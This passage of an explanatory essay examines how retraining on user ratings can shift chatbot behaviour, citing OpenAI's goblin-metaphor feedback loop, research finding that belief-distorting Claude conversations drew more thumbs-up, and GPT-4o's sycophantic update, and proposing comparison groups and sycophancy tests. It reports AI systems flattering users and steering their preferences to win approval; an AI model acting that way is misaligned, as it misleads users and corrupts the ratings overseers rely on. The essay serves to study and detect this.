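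OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop that doesn't involve users. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. The habit spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data. A growing pattern in retrained models therefore doesn't show that users have changed.

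The closest evidence on ratings comes from Sharma and colleagues, who looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations with Claude they studied had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A model trained to predict human preferences, with the explicit aim of favouring helpful, honest and harmless answers, also sometimes scored the more problematic answer higher.

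Such conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, different people may have started giving ratings, or new models may have changed users' behaviour. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one version of the model to the next.

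### Checks on a retrained system

Designers can learn more about how a new version influences users by keeping a comparison group. When a company releases the new version, it could randomly choose some people to stay with the old one for several months. This group would still be influenced by the system, but not by the new version. People with no exposure to the system are harder to find for a product as popular as ChatGPT, and those who have never signed up may differ from users in other ways.

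After a few months, the company can briefly let some people in each group try the other group's version. Suppose the share of answers that receive a thumbs-up is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | People used to the old version | People used to the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 62% |
| New version | 66% | 78% |

An ordinary long-term comparison would show a gain of 8 percentage points, from 70% to 78%. But the new version scores 4 points lower among people used to the old one, who still have the preferences they had before the release. In the earlier terms, learning contributes −4 points and steering 12. The company should count people who leave as well as those who stay, and repeat the brief trial to make sure the result isn't just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

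Part of the steering gain may come from people learning to use a better tool. To find out whether the change is welcome, the company could ask users who still have the old version whether they would want the change it has observed in users of the new one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that estimating the effect of predictions requires a record of the predictions, and often some randomness in them. If a chatbot always flatters people who seem upset, its designers cannot use its logs to separate the effects of flattery from those of being upset. They could randomly vary how agreeable the chatbot is, within safe limits, and record each answer's probability along with the model version, standing instructions and use of memory. OpenAI combined several changes in its April update, then altered the standing instructions a day before beginning the rollback, which would make the effect of each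 change hard to isolate using ordinary usage logs.

GPT-4o might still have passed the test of earlier preferences, because the users in OpenAI's A/B test were accustomed to previous versions and seemed to like the new one. Designers therefore also need a measure that doesn't depend on approval. They could ask a chatbot the same factual question several times, stating a different opinion each time, and check whether the answer changes to match. OpenAI has said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over poor behaviour even when the A/B results look good.
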